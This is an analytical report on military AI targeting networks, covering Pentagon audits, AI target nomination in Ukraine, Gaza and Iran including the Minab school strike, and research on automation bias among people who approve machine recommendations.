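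Part of the difficulty is that the goal has kept changing. The Pentagon first promoted CJADC2 as a way to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful. Murray had warned in 2020 that jamming and limited bandwidth would force a narrower version. Later briefing documents describe CJADC2 as a concept that has no single defined end state and is not primarily about sensors and shooters. In October 2024, officials agreed on 12 functions that its systems should perform, such as keeping track of targets and sharing data with allies. GAO welcomed the list as a clearer target, but there was still no way to tell how close the Pentagon was to reaching it.

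GAO also found that the organisations running experiments had not shared their lessons widely, and that secrecy rules were causing some of the largest delays in sharing data. For example, the United States may have agreements with both Australia and Japan, but it can't put them on the same network if they have no agreement with each other.

The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations, on sharing lessons and on dealing with the main obstacles. It partly accepted the third, for a framework, and replied that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would serve that purpose once it matured. GAO agreed that this could largely work if the process had clear guidance and a way to measure progress. In February 2026, the page for GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) still listed all three as open.

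The Pentagon's inspector general looked more closely at how the United States shares information with allies. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (July 2025) found progress, but the United States was still sharing classified information over many separate networks, mostly one for each partnership. The plan is to replace them with a system that labels each piece of data and uses the label to determine who may see it. But the Pentagon had no common standard for the labels, and the Air Force had not defined what the first usable version of the new network must be able to do. The inspectors watched the network at a 2024 demonstration but could not determine how far it would support CJADC2's goals.

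One of the inspector general's three recommendations was already closed on publication because the Pentagon had approved a standard way to assess the risks of such networks in March 2025. Officials agreed to the other two, which remained open. One concerned labels, and for the other the Air Force promised to define its first version by August 2025. These agreements are a modest achievement, but without them one ally's sighting of a launcher may still be delayed while someone decides whether another ally is allowed to see it.

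In August 2026, three weeks after Capstone 6 ended, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examined NGC2. It praised the Army for listening to users and changing its equipment. For example, soldiers' experience in tests of an interim network had led to recommendations for sturdier, waterproof kits. But the Army wanted to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 budget year, and it had no schedule showing which units would receive the system each year and no estimate of the total cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost more than $1 billion, and the Army had asked for $3.3 billion for 2026. About 89 per cent of that was for radios, satellite links and computers, and only 4 per cent was for the shared data layer.

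The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, for a detailed schedule and a preliminary cost estimate. Army officials had argued that an estimate would be more reliable after the prototypes were tested. This is reasonable, but the Army is already buying. Terrill reported in Military Times that it requested $904 million for research and development in 2027. A month after GAO's report, III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with the new one under the Army's consolidated fielding plan, according to Lawrence.

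GAO's report also contains the closest thing to an independent assessment of the exercises. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is part of the Army but does not develop the equipment, assessed an Ivy Sting trial in January and February 2026. It found the communications resilient and effective, although the trial did not test them at full capacity. Five months before Capstone 6, the command had yet to assess the hardest conditions, and it planned to test next how the data layer and the cloud work together when links are weak or broken.

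### Who retrained the models, and where

None of these accounts credits any of the reported savings to decentralised learning, or describes units combining their model updates. The savings came from connecting systems that had needed people to retype data, from recognition software, and from automatic matching of targets to weapons. Some of the recognition did happen at the tactical edge. In Arizona in 2020, a Gray Eagle drone found a threat with its on-board computer instead of sending the raw data to a command post, but this was inference rather than decentralised learning.

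Several programmes retrained their models between or during exercises. Scarlet Dragon did this centrally, with good feedback from the field. Its developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. Some sat beside the soldiers, and a contractor tested the software continuously. Companies and government agencies could exchange data and software through a secure network with separate areas for different partners. When a soldier reported that an algorithm was failing in bad weather, its developers improved it for everyone.

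Ivy Sting 2 was quicker still, with one week to train the model on the hulks. Ellis did not say which computers did the training, but drone video went up to the cloud, where the people running the models collected it. The training was therefore probably central as well. So on a good network, a force can adapt an existing model to a new set of targets in about a week without decentralised learning. That is about a third of the time for the 20-day update in the camouflage example, although these targets stood still and the team could photograph them as often as it liked.

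Welch said that in future soldiers could fine-tune models at the edge with their own tools, or the Army could pass a specific problem to companies through a standing pipeline. He did not expect soldiers to do much labelling by hand, because the model can learn from each recommendation they accept or reject. Tuning at the edge would be local learning unless units combined their results. Learning from soldiers' responses to recommendations is close to what Vasankari recommends, and carries the same risk of training on hurried mistakes.

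The US Navy's AMMO project has gone furthest in making retraining routine. Its underwater drones search for mines with sonar, and a recognition model that works over one kind of seabed may do badly over another. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, set up a common pipeline in which engineers add new sonar data, retrain the model, test it and send it back to the drones. Those involved say they cut the time for an update from months to days. As publicly described, the training is centralised, with the drones' data going to the engineers and no parameters exchanged between drones.

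If that figure is right, better organisation gave AMMO most of what supporters of decentralised learning hope for. Drones that return to a ship can transfer their recordings by cable, so the slow radio link that would justify decentralised training hardly matters. A better test would involve a unit that cannot get its data out for weeks or an ally that is forbidden to share its data, but none of these exercises included either.

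## What use in war has shown

In war, unlike in the exercises, these networks face an enemy who jams and hides, and civilians are close to the targets. Wartime evidence is less reliable, however, because armies keep their records secret, officials have an interest in defending their campaigns, and many of the people who talk to reporters insist on anonymity. In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, satellite images, published letters and lists of named victims establish some of the facts. But most figures for speed, and nearly all accounts of how a machine's nomination of a target led to a strike, rest on unverified statements.

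### Ukraine: fast guns and short-lived advantages

Early in the full-scale war that began in February 2022, Ukrainian gunners used GIS Arta, a program that takes a target's position from a drone crew or observer and offers it to the guns within range. In May 2022, British press reports credited it with cutting the targeting process from 20 minutes to about one. The reports cited no records to support the figure, and it is unclear whether the minute is counted from when a drone's operator sees a vehicle or from when someone enters its position.

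The Russians managed something similar. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence think tank with good access to Ukrainian officers, reported in 2022 that Russian guns paired with their own drone could fire about three to five minutes after a sighting, but took roughly half an hour when the target's location reached them by other routes. Pairing a drone with an artillery battery removes the headquarters between them, much as US Air Force doctrine recommends, and needs no machine learning.

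Jamming reduces the benefit of these short times from sighting to firing. RUSI estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. Jamming can also make guided weapons miss. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted. The average number of shells needed per hit therefore rose from 1.4 to about 17, even though the time from sighting to firing could have stayed the same.

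Ukrainian developers have responded by moving some of the recognition onto the drone. An attack drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, where it flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. The operator selects a target vehicle while the link still works, and on-board software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar, writing for CSIS in 2025, estimated that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. This is the best evidence from any of the three wars that a trained model at the tactical edge can make an attack succeed when it would otherwise fail, although both manufacturers and units have reasons to report success.

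The operator still chooses the target, but once the link drops, nobody can call the drone back, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target vehicle.

### Two million hours of video

Ukraine also has the largest known collection of battlefield footage for training such models. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, gathers video from drone crews. Its founder told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored two million hours of footage from more than 15,000 crews since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day.

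Divided among 15,000 crews, six terabytes is about 400 megabytes each, which takes a little over five minutes to upload on a 10-megabit link. Crews can upload that much because many of them have commercial satellite or mobile internet behind the front. Low radio bandwidth would justify federated learning, but it is a much smaller problem for the crews than for their drones in flight.

Labelling is harder. Sampled at one frame a second, two million hours of video contain 7.2 billion frames, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 20 million hours, so somebody has to choose which small part of the footage to label. The extra work of turning stored video into training data may help to explain why Vasankari, visiting in July 2025, saw little coordinated use of pilots' recordings while OCHI was reporting an enormous archive.

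In early 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, announced that allies and their companies could use Ukrainian battlefield data, including millions of labelled images, to train their own models. He said partners train on a platform that Ukraine controls, without direct access to the underlying databases.

As in federated learning, the model is sent to the data. But Ukraine has already collected the data from thousands of crews, and the announcement did not mention combining partners' updates. From the public evidence, training appears to be centralised, with restrictions on who can see what. For an ally that is not allowed to take the images home, this solves much of the problem federated learning was meant to solve, provided that one country will host everything and the others trust it with their models.

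### Gaza: twenty seconds a name

In the Gaza war that followed Hamas's attack of October 2023, Israel used AI to nominate many targets, with little checking. Two well-known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Israeli officials have boasted about how quickly the army nominates targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its new software had produced 100 in a day during the war of May 2021. In early November 2023, about four weeks into the next war, the Israeli military said its targets division had identified more than 12,000 targets, or about 430 a day, though some may have been listed before the fighting began. These official figures measure output and do not show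 how many of the targets were correct.

Six anonymous intelligence officers described Lavender to Yuval Abraham for an investigation published in April 2024 by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. According to the officers, the army checked several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 per cent were of people linked to Hamas, and then allowed staff to rely on the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure that the person was a man.

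At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve 180 names an hour, six times the rate of the officer in the earlier queuing example. Going through 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at that pace, compared with 1,233 hours at two minutes each. The faster pace saved about 1,000 hours, or 13 days for ten officers working eight-hour shifts. A few dozen more staff could have saved as much time, so it is hard to see the haste as a military necessity.

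The check the officer described was also poorly suited to catching the errors. If an error rate of 10 per cent held for the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. If nearly all of them were men, checking that a target was male would catch almost none of the mistakes. The 10 per cent figure depends on what the army counted as a link to Hamas, and it does not count militants whom the software missed. It also does not show how many people were killed by mistake, since the army did not attack everyone on the list, and many of those who died in the strikes were relatives and neighbours who were never on it.

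The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently under the army's rules and international law. The dispute over what Lavender is may be partly about wording, because a database that ranks people by their likely membership fits both descriptions. Whether analysts examined each name properly is a question of fact. Their computers presumably recorded when someone opened and approved each file, but the army has not released those records.

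### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

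In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to preselected lists of targets, which planners drew up before the strikes began. The 1,000 strikes, one every 86 seconds, therefore show how many approved targets the force could attack at once, but not how quickly anyone found or approved a target.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites anonymous people involved in an internal Pentagon review. They said that staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and that Maven had condensed much of that work into several minutes. This figure covers one stage of planning and is not a sensor-to-shooter time, which would mean little for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

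The United States also set this deadline itself, by deciding to hit so many sites before Iran could respond, whereas in the launcher example the enemy's crew decide how long the opportunity lasts. That may have been sound planning for missile batteries and command posts that could disperse, but it did not justify hurrying over every site on the list.

Striking faster did not settle the war. According to Axios's sources, Cooper told the White House in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

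### The school in Minab

On the first morning, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, and a local prosecutor later lowered the toll to 156.

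The school occupied a building that had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, three public entrances opened, a sports field marked out and the walls painted blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school had advertised itself openly online for years.

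By September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Within two weeks of it, officials told the New York Times that a preliminary inquiry had found American forces at fault, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with two sources of its own. In May, Cooper said the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise-missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. In September, it found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

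The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. The investigating officer submitted a report in April, according to press accounts cited in a letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026), but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that it was still unpublished. A separate Army inquiry, which has no bearing on Minab, reached the press in December. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes the heavily redacted report on an Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. Defences had intercepted most of the Iranian attack, but this drone went undetected, and a network can't pass on a target that none of its sensors has found.

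### Why nobody caught the mistake

Because the official report is secret, the explanations for Minab come mostly from anonymous officials, and they point to several failures in a row.

The first was an old Defense Intelligence Agency record that still marked the building as a military target when it reached Central Command, according to the New York Times. The agency had given Iran's navy a lower priority than its missiles. Officers were supposed to check old data against newer satellite images.

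According to press reports that the senators cite, an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but entered it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the one that planners use, and that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old.

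Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed alerts about badly outdated intelligence. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform on which the Pentagon develops its targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

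The officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave two further causes. Some of Central Command's staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent information. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, leaving one of the ten team members at Central Command. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether it would have identified the problem.

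Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is probably right about its contract, since two people familiar with the contracts also said the government is mainly responsible for the data. But a company can meet its contract and still sell a product that leads busy people to expect a check it doesn't make. A person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already found some.

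How far AI was to blame is disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, even though Maven worked with a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude, to pick out points of interest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blames people rather than AI, and suggests that software able to read more images and web pages might have prevented the error. The September accounts of over-reliance do not really contradict this, because people let the record go out of date and may also have assumed that a machine would detect the problem.

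Two of the anonymous accounts are harder to reconcile. In one, commanders bypassed warnings displayed on the platform, which would mean somebody knew the intelligence was old; in the other, staff were waiting for Maven to warn them, so they presumably saw no warning. Both could be true of different people using different screens, or one could be wrong. The sources may also have had their own motives, since a story about software or staff cuts shifts blame away from the officers who approved the list.

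Assessment, the last step of the kill chain, should help to settle such questions, but here it seems to have stopped early. Cohen's sources say that analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week and found the United States responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. A US official, however, told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. The sources also say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned while it was still planning strikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a human or a machine decides.

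### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses argued that software can shape a strike while leaving a person formally responsible for it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation and stop it in time, and said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

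Her warning fits the allegations about Lavender well. Twenty seconds is too short to examine the evidence against anybody, and the officer's approval added little to the machine's rating. A shortage of time is a less convincing explanation for Minab. The building had been separate from the base for about ten years, the analyst's note was nearly seven years old, and the administration had spent weeks planning the war, according to the senators. Targeting moved faster than checking only in the final rush, and checkers had years before that to correct the database entry.

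### What the logs would settle

Outsiders know about the mistaken strike on the school at Minab because it killed more than 150 people beside a public road, in front of their families. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would probably have gone unnoticed. One known mistake among the first 1,000 targets therefore does not establish an error rate of one in a thousand. The true rate for that day could be ten times as high without anyone outside the Pentagon knowing.

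Even the known cases are disputed. The UN mission blamed American forces for a second strike that day, on a sports centre in Lamerd, which killed or injured 22 civilians. Central Command said in March that it had launched no strikes into the city.

A few fields from the targeting software's records would be enough to answer most of these questions: when somebody last confirmed what each building was, which warnings appeared and who dismissed them, and especially how long each reviewer kept a file open and how many nominations reviewers rejected. If 10 per cent of the nominations on a list are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 8 per cent is probably catching many of the errors, whereas one who rejects 0.1 per cent is not. Neither the American nor the Israeli military has published such figures, and Ukraine has published no comparable record for its artillery.

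### Would retraining have helped?

The reported faults call for different remedies, and only some of them involve a model.

| Reported fault | Who reports it | Most likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shells miss once Russia adapts its jamming | Testimony to Congress | New guidance or tactics |
| Lavender learned from people wrongly labelled as militants | An anonymous source, in +972 Magazine | Correct labels, then retraining |
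| Officers approve names in about 20 seconds | An anonymous officer, in +972 Magazine | More time or fewer nominations |
| The Minab record is years out of date | Satellite images and anonymous officials | Linked databases and recent images |
| Commanders bypass warnings about old intelligence | Anonymous sources, in CNN's report | A rule that stops the strike until somebody checks |

Lavender is the clearest candidate for retraining. A source who had worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers, because the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If so, the model learned to mark people who communicated and moved like civil defence workers, and retraining it from scratch with stricter labels should have reduced those errors. But commanders also chose how high a person's rating had to be for that person to count as a target.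 According to the officers, commanders lowered this threshold when they wanted more targets, and each time even a better model would have produced more wrong names.

Retraining a recognition model could have done little at Minab. The model might have learned to spot new fences and playgrounds, but the analyst had already spotted them in 2019. The information that the building was now a school was not passed on, and linking two databases would have been enough to do that. Federated learning would not have helped, because it can train a shared model to recognise schools from above but does not transmit the fact that a particular building has become one.

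Newer images and models would not have guaranteed a better answer either. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes a test published in November 2026 by Vals, a company that evaluates AI. Vals gave several leading models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, which clearly showed the wall, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69 per cent of trials when told the images were real and 72 per cent when told they came from a video game.

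The test did not use Maven, and it does not show that any of these models played a part in the strike. The researchers also asked for targets, sometimes exactly three, which pushes a model towards marking something, but staff ordered to fill a list feel similar pressure. The result is evidence against Semafor's suggestion that a closer look by AI would have saved the school, at least if the AI is asked only to find targets and not to look for reasons to remove them.

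One third-hand allegation from the war does concern a mistake by the AI itself. Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* (roughly, "How AI let down Trump's war on Iran"), summarising O'Connor's article, relays a CNN report that AI-generated intelligence wrongly placed parts for a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese cargo ship. American forces were already moving to force the ship to accept a search when the error was discovered. Without knowing which model was wrong, or why, it is impossible to say whether retraining would have prevented the error.

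Retraining matters most in Ukraine, where camouflage, jamming and vehicles change within weeks and the recognition models on drones have to be updated to match. For fixed sites on a target list, checking each site again is more useful than retraining, and it takes less time than the rush at the start of the Iran war would suggest. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a site with a recent satellite image and search for its name online, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours of work, which 20 analysts could finish in a little over eight hours.

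## Studies of people who approve machine recommendations

Armed forces that use AI to nominate targets usually answer critics by pointing to the person who approves each attack. That person's control depends on how often they would notice and reject a wrong nomination. Wartime accounts, such as that of the officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on a name, describe how long approval took but not how often errors were caught. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. Accident inquiries show what real crews saw and missed when they thought they were under attack.

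People can make two opposite mistakes with a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept it without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when there is good reason to think it is right.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) taught about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

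Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The predicted rate after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge of AI, 25 per cent for those with a middling amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI might make them more trusting than no course. But the researchers didn't assign people's levels of knowledge, so something else about the participants may explain the differences. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

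The advice was right about half the time, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The study also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds after AI advice, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they always came last. The time limit applied to the participant's own identification, not to the decision whether to accept the advice.

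### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

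| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer after right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

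Wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The analysis adjusts for the cadets' better practice scores and greater knowledge of AI, so neither seems to explain the whole gap. The remaining difference might come from military training, from whatever leads people to apply to West Point, or from AI becoming far more familiar in the three years between the surveys.

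It is doubtful that the last row of the table shows strong aversion to algorithms in both groups, as Kahn and colleagues conclude. About half of the advice was right, so 45 per cent of all rounds is about nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. The number of rounds suggests that the figure includes rounds in which participants were right from the start and had nothing to change.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the adviser was no more accurate when described as tested. The cadets were therefore responding to a label, and would presumably have responded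 to a false one too. They responded much the same way to a human adviser as to an AI.

An officer approving targets would probably do worse than these cadets. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while targeting software usually nominates a target first, so the officer has no earlier judgement to compare it with. The adviser was also no more accurate than chance, which gave the cadets no reason to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

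Explanations from the software may not solve the problem. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues also cite, the most effective designs make people check the output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For example, a caption such as "long chassis, launch tubes" may persuade an officer that a lorry is a launcher. Asking the officer to identify the vehicle before the software's label appears would restore an independent judgement, but it would take time that the software was supposed to save.

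### Human and machine planners

The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) compared human planners with planning software. DASH-2 took place in Las Vegas in August 2025. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that serving operators, companies and software developers took part, and that the organisers included the Air Force's battle-management team and the human-performance wing of its research laboratory. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* describes the task as working out detailed options for striking a set of targets with the forces assigned.

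The software made its recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without it. The Department of War reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude told a conference that not all the machine's plans would work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his measured assessment with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release.

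Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, so in practice software would have to rank the solutions and show the commander only a few.

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, also in Las Vegas, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Nellis Air Force Base reports that the software produced a plan in less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were "viable" and "tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the people's plans. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force scored the plans itself and found that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the people.

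An error here seems to mean a plan that the Air Force's evaluators judged unworkable or tactically unsound. The percentages alone do not show how strictly the evaluators judged, how many plans they scored or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, and the best human team might have done much better than 48 per cent. Even so, a gap of 49 points is hard to explain by scoring alone, and software that plans this well would help a busy headquarters.

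These results do not show whether an officer could pick out the 3 per cent of machine plans that were bad, because producing good plans is a different task from approving them. People whose own plans fail half the time may be poor judges of someone else's, although spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one.

### The Vincennes: accurate data, mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded its data and the operators' actions, so investigators could compare what the screens showed with what the crew believed. Their report is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

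The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by airliners and military aircraft, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One operator picked up a transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airfield area instead of adjusting it to follow the Airbus.

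Several of the crew then saw what they expected to see. The system showed the aircraft climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Some operators remembered it at about 7,800 feet, and one of them remembered it descending at 445 knots. Another kept reporting that it was losing height, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. When another officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides, which the aircraft was not approaching head-on, judged it to be no threat.

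The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, and during that time he gave most of his attention to the gunboats. Investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of data to fit an expected story, may have played a major role. They found no negligence by the crew and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. The captain relied on the ship's large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that the Navy consider adding an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

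Kahn and colleagues cite this case as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. But according to the inquiry, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied accurate heights and speeds, which the crew misread or ignored. Investigators still thought that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. The chairman was less sure that the altitude would have settled the matter, because an attacking aircraft could have been at the same height.

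### Patriot: mistaken software, trusting crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system's software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

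According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the crew's screen in the Tornado case showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified as one. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Its board of inquiry blamed overly broad classification criteria, weak rules of engagement, and a doctrine that trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment also contributed.

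The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, so they had a strong reason not to wait. They also had few other sources of information. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was operating in autonomous mode because of the state of its communications equipment. The crew could refuse to fire, but almost all the information they might have based a refusal on came from the system that had misclassified the aircraft.

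Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the Army had not passed this on effectively to crews through training or procedures. Crews practised routines more than judgement, and units often gave inexperienced soldiers key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* sorts the causes of automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. Hawley attributes much of the problem to the organisation, so telling console operators to be more careful would not have been enough.

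Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. American batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, so the batteries shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 sorties. As in the earlier example of rare radar signals, a system can be right about almost every friendly aircraft and still be wrong nearly one time in five when it fires.

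The Defense Science Board called for more operator control and better identification equipment. It also acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would need largely automatic operation, for which Patriot had been designed. Crews in the 2003 war mostly faced a different situation, in which they would have done better to assume that an unknown aircraft was friendly.

### The case for trusting the machine

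The opposing view is that machines may make fewer identification errors than tired or frightened people. Vasankari argues that bias, emotion and fatigue distort human judgement, and that a properly programmed AI might follow ethical guidelines more consistently. Vasankari also thinks people hold machines to a higher standard, examining every accident involving an autonomous system while accepting widespread human error.

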